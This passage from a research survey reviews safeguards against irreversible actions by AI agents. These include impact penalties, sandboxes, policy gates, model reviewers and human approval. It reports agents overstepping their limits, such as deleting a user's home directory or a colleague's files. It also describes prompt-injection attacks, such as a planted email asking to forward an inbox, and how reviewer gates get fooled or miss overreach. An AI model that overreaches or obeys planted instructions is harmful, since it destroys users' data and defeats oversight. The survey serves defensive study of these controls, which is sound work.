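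*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies a more direct penalty. Its agents do each other favours that can break an absent team's work. Penalising favours that harmed the absent team cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The rate at which agents did favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. An automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier changes seemed to help agents keep doing favours in safer ways. Both this penalty and OpenAI's training of Codex to leave users' edits alone target one kind of harm that researchers had already identified, so neither tests whether a general penalty for change would protect something nobody had listed.

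Nobody appears to have shown that a general impact measure can prevent irreversible damage by a language-model agent on a real computer system. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the text of an agent's runs to estimate how much it can influence its surroundings, but the estimate is used to evaluate agents, not to penalise them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the standard way of connecting models to tools lets a developer label a tool "destructive", but the label is only advisory.

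### Applying a penalty to the shared drive

The clean-up job shows why it is so hard to move beyond grid worlds. If the agent can permanently delete any file on the drive, every combination of remaining files is a separate state. A drive with only 300 files has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Even if a computer could calculate relative reachability, the penalty for each further deletion would shrink. The first permanent deletion removes half of all the combinations, for a penalty of 0.5, whether the file is the lease or a preview image. The second removes half of what is left and adds 0.25. The eleventh adds less than 0.0005, so an agent that has already deleted ten worthless images has almost no reason to spare the lease. The scale in attainable utility preservation can prevent this shrinking, but a penalty based on random goals still wouldn't treat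 the lease as more important than the images.

Inaction is also hard to define. Doing nothing all night may let the drive fill up, and stopping halfway through moving a folder may be worse than finishing or never starting. The practice would have to choose a safe default for each stage of the job.

Effects on people are the hardest to measure. If the agent emails a confidential drawing to a stranger, the files on the drive don't change. An impact measure can detect the loss only if it includes what the stranger now knows and might do. But penalising the agent for changing what people think or do would prevent it from sending almost any useful email.

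A much cruder measure could still be useful. Every earlier state can still be restored after a file is moved to the holding folder, so even a simple penalty for lost options would be lower for moving the file than for deleting it. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high impact score as a reason to ask the designer for guidance. The practice's software could count the files a command would remove that have no second copy, and ask the office manager whenever the count is above zero. Learned estimates of reversibility might extend this to actions whose effects are harder to count.

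## Tests of automated gates that stop or hold an action

A gate is software that stops or holds an agent's action, for example by asking the office manager before a command deletes the only copy of some data. Unlike an impact penalty, a gate leaves the agent's goal unchanged. The most widely used coding agents now have built-in gates, and both their developers and outside researchers have measured how often these gates are wrong.

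### From a proposed action to a decision

An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that a tool call has a fixed structure of a tool name and a few labelled values, while a model's reasoning is free text. A call to delete a file might consist of the name "delete" and the file's location. The harness passes the call to the gate before running it. The gate classifies the call, then allows it, blocks it, holds it until a condition is met, or sends it to a person.

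When a gate blocks a call, it usually returns a reason so that the agent can look for a safer route. After a wrong block, the agent may therefore need only one more attempt. Developers also limit how long an agent can keep trying. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

### Why most alarms can be false

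A gate can miss a harmful action or stop a harmless one. Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a gate catches 85% of the harmful ones and stops 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 85 | 999 | 1,084 |
| Let through | 15 | 98,901 | 98,916 |

Only 8% of the 1,084 alarms are real. A person checking them all would see nearly twelve false alarms for each real one, which makes careless checking more likely. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 185 alarms, 46% of them real. The person would have much less to check, but the same 15 harmful actions would still go through without an alarm. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the actions delete preview images or leases.

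### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

A sandbox is a gate that restricts an agent's commands to a closed-off environment, regardless of their purpose. By default, OpenAI's Codex has no network access and can edit files only in its workspace, the folder for the current project. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model decides. Users can approve a command that needs to run outside the sandbox, or allow network access to chosen sites.

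*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of coding work at OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox.

Some evidence suggests that sandboxes prevent accidents. After users complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic reviewer. The model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home directory, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. A sandbox that confined the model to the project folder should have prevented this. But Sottiaux did not say how many people used each mode, and OpenAI was explaining a fault in its own product.

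A sandbox can't protect what is inside it, and the lease is on the drive that the clean-up agent is supposed to tidy. The practice would therefore also need narrower permissions, such as an account that can move files to the holding folder but can't erase them. The PocketOS agent's token, by contrast, allowed far more than its original job required.

People also loosen restrictions that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had permitted every command beginning with "python", and Python code can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for commands by June 2026, and that many of these permissions were similarly broad. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest ones.

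### Policies that ordinary code can check

A written policy can be more selective. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the system asks the user. A ban on deletions in the contracts folder would fit the same pattern. Each check takes milliseconds and gives the same result every time.

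The researchers' hand-written rules intercepted more than 90% of unsafe code. They also stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in the test, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. When OpenAI's older model o1 wrote the robot's rules, they caught 71% of the hazards. The researchers wrote the code rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the code result shows that rules can express known dangers but doesn't show whether people will foresee them. It also reveals little about deletion, because the agent didn't run any code in the 30 tasks in the category "delete sensitive files".

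Progent blocks every tool call that no rule allows. In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email, which include posting a summary of recent messages to the user's chat account. The policy lets the agent read 20 recent emails and post only to that account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to obey, the call fails because no rule allows it to send email.

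Nobody could write a new policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it from the user's task and revises it as the agent learns more. A separate program called a solver, which works out by logic whether one set of rules fits inside another, compares each revision with the current policy. If *P* is the current policy, *P*′ the proposed one, and *A* the set of calls that a policy allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

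*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

*P*′ therefore allows nothing that *P* did not, and any wider policy needs approval. So even if planted text misleads the model that drafts the policy, the agent can't gain a new permission unnoticed. In the tests, only 6% of revisions would have widened the policy.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an agent with no defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. In this test, the researchers had the software automatically approve every widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model now, but the solver's comparison doesn't depend on the model.

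*Progent* guarantees only that the agent stays within the policy, and the policy can be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that it is easy to make mistakes when writing policies by hand. If someone at the practice had saved the lease in a folder of old renderings, a rule allowing deletions there would let the agent delete the lease.

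### A second model as reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model judges whether the user authorised an action. Auto mode has been the default on individual and team plans since August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in newer versions.

Most calls never reach the reviewer. Auto mode allows tools that only read, as well as edits to files inside the project, because the user can normally inspect those edits in the version history. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again, reasoning step by step.

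Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff and on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone too far. The last two columns apply the resulting rates to the earlier example of 100 harmful actions in 100,000.

| | Missed | Harmless calls stopped | False alarms in the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 8,492 | 1% |
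| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 400 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the shared history.

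The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. In tests, including both also made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Without them, however, the reviewer often can't tell whether the agent looked up a file name or made it up.

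Anthropic has since tightened the system. It hired Apollo Research to attack the reviewer, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the resulting changes. The reviewer now checks for unsaved work before a Git command that could discard it, and it never approves sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks. In another test, it blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands that researchers planted in coding sessions.

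Codex's Auto-review relies more on the sandbox. It reviews only actions that need to leave the sandbox or otherwise require approval. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. This reviewer does receive tool outputs, and it can run its own read-only checks but rarely does.

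Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, which included irreversible operations. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right to approve them. The researchers acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review and don't expect a system of this kind to offer firm guarantees.

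Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results don't show which gate works better, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even with their permission checks turned off, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. With full access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against Sol, so the sandbox and Auto-review together stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked.

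### When the user hasn't stated the limits

An independent test gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 software maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the automated reviewer approved.

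| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the reviewers could tell the two kinds of action apart to a statistically significant degree. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output. The reviewers could not have known these rules, though they could have been more suspicious of a vague request.

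The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The share of out-of-scope actions the reviewers approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked no more than 3% of authorised actions. When the agents worked from the fuller requests, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

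More capable reviewers didn't reliably help without the added sentence. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 with a stronger model. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the detailed second review and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another test, up from 23.

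Even clear limits didn't settle every decision. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as medium risk and poorly authorised, yet approved 16 of them. It usually cited a small or reversible effect among its reasons. That might be sensible for a preview image, but a reviewer that overestimates how easily an action can be undone will approve actions it should stop.

These rates are compatible with the companies' figures because the tests differ. Yang and colleagues chose a benchmark with ambiguous instructions, and many of its actions, such as restarting the wrong service, are less dangerous than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic tested. But the practice's instruction to delete whatever it "no longer needs" is just as ambiguous, so its clean-up job looks more like this benchmark than the companies' tests.

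### The same command in two folders

The effect of a command also depends on where it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which is meant to remove a project's temporary files. Each project defines "clean" in its own file. In one folder the command deletes only temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its version history. A gate that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

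The Caper gate first runs a command in a disposable sandbox. It saves the sandbox's state, records which files the command changes and which network connections it attempts, and sends a short report to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved state.

The researchers tested it on 102 tasks with a harmful action hidden inside a tool. They paired each task with one that looked identical but had a harmless tool.

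| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | |
| CARE, mostly fixed rules | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same reviewer with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the reviewer prevented a lot of harm only by being suspicious of nearly everything. With a model's prediction of the effects instead of the real report, the reviewer prevented slightly more harm but was still just as likely to block a harmless twin, so the improvement came from observing what the command did. The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command.

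In the accident with the 48,000 files, a trial run on a faithful copy would have listed the developer's live files among those deleted. Trial runs don't work for emails or payments, because trying one out means actually sending it, which is what the gate should prevent. A command may also behave differently on its second run.

The text of an action also may not reveal where its details came from. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, while the invoice itself says to pay account C. The amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. Their gate tracks these sources and compares the proposed payment with an alternative, so it may be able to choose paying B instead of leaving the invoice unpaid. They argue that blocking is also an action with its own downsides, which a gate with a fixed danger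 threshold ignores.

### Does the reviewer share the agent's mistakes?

All three products Yang and colleagues tested use a reviewer from the same company as the agent, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. If the agent mistakes a live folder for an old copy, a reviewer running a similar model might accept the mistake.

Their results don't show how much this matters, because Qwen Code's miss rate was between the other two and each reviewer judged a different set of actions. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer still helps because it isn't trying to finish the user's task. Hiding the agent's explanations, as Anthropic does, should also prevent some shared errors, but neither measure helps if both models lack the same fact.

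Giving the reviewer better information helped more than using a stronger model in these studies, provided the reviewer also knew the limits. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the output of earlier tools and the owner and status of each target. This information cut the overall miss rate from 9% to 1% when the limits were stated, but barely changed it, from 58% to 59%, when they were not. For the clean-up job, telling the reviewer how many copies exist and that nobody may delete an only copy would probably help more than switching to a reviewer from another company.

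### Changes between looking and acting

A gate's decision can be right when it is made but out of date by the time the action takes effect. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads that a saved dataset has passed its checks and decides to put it into live use, but someone else may change the record before the agent acts. The paper compares three guards that check the record again when the action takes effect.

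| What happened in between | Guard that blocks if anything changed | Guard that blocks if this record changed | Guard that rechecks the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data failed a later check | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone logged an audit of the data | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone wrote an unrelated note | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Share of 1,600 harmless changes blocked | 100% | 80% | 0% |

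The tests covered 16 operations on a real database, including deleting files and granting access. All three guards prevented every unsafe change that their conditions covered. With the guard that rechecked the conditions, 74.4% of all attempts ended safely and successfully, compared with 38.1% for the guard on the record and 29.0% for the strictest guard.

The check has to be part of the same database operation as the write. When the software checked first and wrote a moment later, and the researchers changed the data in between, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. The surrounding software also has to record which version the agent read. When the guard relied on a version number supplied by the model, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because a model sometimes wrote the wrong number and it happened to match the new version.

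The guard rechecks only the conditions on its list. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the list didn't cover, all five got past it. In the clean-up job, the conditions might be that nobody has opened the file since the job listed it, and that a second copy exists. The first is easy to recheck on the drive. The second may depend on the archive firm, which could discard its copy just after confirming that it has one, so the practice would need the firm to agree to keep it.

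### Approving steps one by one over a long run

Many gates start fresh with each task. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach fails when an agent works unattended for many rounds, finding its own tasks and saving notes for later. Small risks also add up over the rounds. A gate with an independent 5% chance of failing in each round has a 51% chance of failing at least once in 14 rounds.

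The main argument holds even if the failures are not independent. Suppose a harmful sequence of rounds and a harmless one give the gate the same information within each round. No gate that looks only inside the rounds can tell them apart, however capable its model is. For example, the clean-up agent might guess on Monday that the archive firm keeps copies of all contracts and save that guess as a note. On Thursday it reads the note as an established fact and deletes the lease. A gate would find nothing to stop on Monday, and the deletion would look reasonable on Thursday. A gate could catch the problem only by recording where the note came from.

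The paper's system, LoopHarness, keeps such records between rounds. It tracks the source of each task and saved note, counts certain irreversible actions against a budget, and carries forward a risk score:

new score = max(this round's risk, *γ* × old score)

*γ* is normally below 1, so old warnings fade. Once the agent breaks one of a list of definite rules, such as the rule against treating an untrusted note as trusted without authorisation, *γ* becomes 1 and the score can't fall for the rest of the session. Otherwise, risky actions would be allowed again after a fixed wait. A legitimate deletion doesn't raise the score just because it is important, so a busy but honest agent doesn't gradually lose its permissions.

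The researchers prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions stays below a fixed limit however many rounds are run, provided that every such action goes through the system and the reviewing model has at least some minimum chance of detecting a violation. In tests, attacks that spanned multiple rounds succeeded between 88.4% and 97.6% of the time against the other defences and 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness. In runs without an attack, LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the tasks.

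The researchers designed those attacks around the weakness that LoopHarness fixes, so the difference would probably be smaller elsewhere. The tests also don't show how well it would catch an honest agent's false assumption. The budget is still easy to adopt. If the practice allowed 20 permanent deletions a week and held the rest for the manager, an agent acting on a mistaken belief could delete at most 20 files before somebody checked.

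### Fixed rules against model judgment

Shi and colleagues want security decisions to come from fixed rules, because a small change in wording or an attacker's influence may change a model's decision. Their strongest evidence is that no attack succeeded on either of their benchmarks once people had written or reviewed the policies. Rules can also block fewer legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes a test of a multi-layer gate on 50 legitimate actions. At its strictest setting, the gate blocked 18 of them, and all of the blocks came from the layers that used models.

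The case for using judgment over fixed rules is that people can't write down everything they mean. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". It can approve a risky action because the user clearly asked for it, and block a similar one when the user didn't. In practice, people often write rules that are too broad to protect much, as the standing permissions in Claude Code show. CARE, which relies mostly on rules, hardly reduced the harm from hidden actions. However, Anthropic's reviewer did little better on that test, so the result mainly supports checking an action's effects.

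The results from Yang and colleagues narrow the disagreement. Most of the reviewers' errors disappeared once someone had stated the limits, which a written policy also requires. Ordinary code can often enforce limits that definite. A program that looks up a file's owner will apply "delete only Alex's files" every time if the ownership records are right, whereas the reviewers still missed 8% to 26% of violations.

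OpenAI and Anthropic already combine fixed rules with a model reviewer. OpenAI puts a fixed sandbox around the agent and advises users to adjust the sandbox's boundary before asking the reviewer to approve more. Anthropic has added rules that its reviewer can't override, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. For the clean-up job, fixed rules should protect the files that the practice already knows it must keep, such as contracts and files with no other copy. A model can then review the remaining deletions, where a missed error would usually do less harm.

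## Evidence on human approval: what people catch and what they wave through

Rules and model reviewers refer some decisions to a person, and many organisations treat that person's approval as the final safeguard. The protection lost by removing human approval depends on how many bad actions the person would have stopped. Several experiments from 2026 measure this for AI agents.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

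In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a made-up day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven served the day's goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

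One group had to allow or refuse every action. For another group, a model automatically approved eight of the needed actions and sent the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to participants for a decision. The remaining participants set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

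| | Decided on every action | Decided on what the model passed on | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People blocked little of the work they needed done. Those who decided on every action blocked 5.9% of it, and the group with the model blocked 3.1%. Completion also stayed high among the people who wrote rules, whose "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 needed actions.

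Writing rules added so little protection because people chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases. They then had to decide during the day, when they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. A "never" rule for private information would not have blocked any needed action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

| Overreach | Approved when deciding on everything | Approved when the model passed it on | Approved under an "ask" rule |
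|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column leaves out people who had already chosen "never", so it overstates how permissive the rule-writers were. But even counting everyone, 60% of overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. That difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules group and the group with the model did not. Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

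Not every approval was a mistake, since most people seem to have been happy for the assistant to call the airport. But people also approved 24 of 56 requests for the kinds of actions they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take, which is harder to explain. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and no real money or data was at stake. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much an approval system protects them.

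### Approval in everyday use

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The 73% is an upper limit because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, where approving each step takes longer.

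Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, based on the agent's instructions and the conversation around each call. That context would often not show whether a deleted file had a backup. Anthropic's post leaves the precise definition of "irreversible" to an appendix.

The post doesn't report how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved. If the share was 73%, the same as for other calls, about 2,200 of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls went ahead with nobody involved. The true number could be lower if developers add approval steps where mistakes are permanent, or higher because the 73% figure overstates human involvement.

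Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more, which isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The most common reason users gave for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Interrupting works for a mistake that develops over several minutes, but it won't stop a deletion that finishes before anyone reads the command.

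Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests in Anthropic's earlier post and 97% in its August 2026 figures. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, but people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they spotted a danger.

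### One dangerous command among routine ones

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many harmless ones. To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

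Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain all of that decline, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't easily explain why five in six missed the command early on. They may have had no reason to expect such a command.

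Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands and let through only six that a tester had caught. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. A person who checks as these testers did adds almost nothing to a good model reviewer. However, Anthropic published the study to support making its reviewer the default, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so an owner might take more care.

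People do much better in some settings. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players caught about two-thirds of the threats across 40,000 plays of a game about approving commands. The game presumably made players more alert to threats than they would be on a normal working day. Several of its prompts were hard to judge without knowing how the user's machine was set up.

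According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. Turan's simulated reviewer has this chance of catching a dangerous action on review number *n*:

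reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

*C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, but only 20% from the 65th onwards. In a test on 125 mostly difficult actions, sending all of them to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions to the reviewer reduced that to 42%, even though the gate approved some dangerous actions itself. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything also looks far too generous compared with the 17% in Anthropic's experiment.

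### Accepting an answer that looks right

Even careful people can approve a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Real systems may be wrong less often, but that could make each error harder to notice.

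The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra work. Approval requests also make agreeing easier than refusing, since agreeing takes one click and refusing usually means finding out what went wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) also found that people often miss faults in a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills a series of tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time, so asking them how sure they were would not have flagged most of these failures.

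Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a task where the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall catch rates were almost the same before and after a visible failure.

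### What a person can check in eight seconds

People who decided on every action in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds over each one, long enough to read about 32 words at 240 words a minute. In that time, the architecture practice's office manager could read "delete lease_old_scan.pdf" and recognise the file name, but couldn't find out whether the archive firm has a copy.

If an agent proposes an action every five seconds, it proposes 720 an hour. A person who spends eight seconds on each can review 450 an hour, so either the agent waits or the queue grows by 270 an hour. If a proper check takes two minutes, the person can review only 30 an hour. A developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said an agent "kind of defeats the point of being faster" if it needs a click every ten seconds.

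The reviewer's workload is much smaller if the agent asks only about irreversible actions. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, that would mean about six requests an hour, which would take 12 minutes to check properly. If the gate also held 1% of harmless actions by mistake, it would add seven more requests and another 14 minutes. Somebody in the office could manage this, provided the gate can tell which actions are irreversible.

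One approval can also allow a lot of damage. The script in the accident with the 48,000 files deleted about 540 files a second. A request to run it would have looked like a single action, and to catch the problem, the reviewer would have had to notice that the script followed links. Stopping it after ten seconds would still have left about 5,400 files deleted.

### When European law requires a person

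European law requires human involvement in some automated decisions about people. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law permits, but under the first two the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Guidance from EU data protection authorities rules out token review and expects the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Mitchell and colleagues summarize it as requiring that overseers can watch for anomalies and automation bias, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. The Act as passed in 2024 set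 August 2026 as the starting date for most listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the dates in the Act's current text may differ. Neither article is likely to cover the clean-up job, because deleting old drawings isn't a decision about a person.

### Rare questions or routine clicks

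Many developers want to reserve approval for a few irreversible actions because they think people pay attention to requests they seldom see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the main agent platforms are converging on a pause before consequential actions, but adds that both Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of 107 practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully in general, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were describing their own habits, so they probably overstated how careful they are.

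The experiments give this view only weak support. In Yan's study, people who saw 10 requests instead of 18 spent longer on each, about 12 seconds, but blocked no more overreach. Ten requests in a few minutes is still frequent, though, and Anthropic's testers were working through routine commands even at the start. People may well pay attention when an agent asks once a week about something they own and could lose for good, but neither study tested this.

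The opposing view is that approval is mostly a formality whose main effect is to shift blame. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, whose tools give them little help with it. In Yan's study, a log of the rule-writers' sessions would show a person authorising 90% of the overreach that went ahead. If one of those actions had caused a real loss, the company that built the agent could have cited that person's approval. That would be unfair to somebody who had eight seconds and a line reading "python3 setup.py". It would be more reasonable if the person had seen what the action would do, had time to check and could refuse without getting into trouble for the delay.

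Even a poor reviewer can be worth asking when the stakes are high enough. On the earlier figures for the lease, a reviewer who misses as many errors as Anthropic's testers did is still worth asking if the model has more than about a 0.018% chance of being wrong, or one in 5,400. For a file worth 100, the chance would have to be above 37%. The evidence that people approve actions carelessly is therefore a good reason to stop asking about ordinary files, but not about the lease.

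The practice could also make the manager's job easier by sending five doubtful files instead of 3,000, and by showing how many copies of each exist and who last opened it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, which may be difficult in an office with one manager. An easier precaution is to add an invented contract to the list every few weeks and check whether the manager removes it. If the manager keeps approving its deletion, the practice shouldn't rely on that approval to protect the lease.

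## Predicting what cannot be undone, and building systems that can undo more

The office manager could give the lease proper attention if software identified the permanent deletions and made the others easy to reverse. Robotics researchers were working on predicting which actions can't be undone long before language-model agents existed, because a robot that breaks itself while learning can't learn anything more. Work on undoing a language model's actions is more recent.

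### Exploring only where there is a way home

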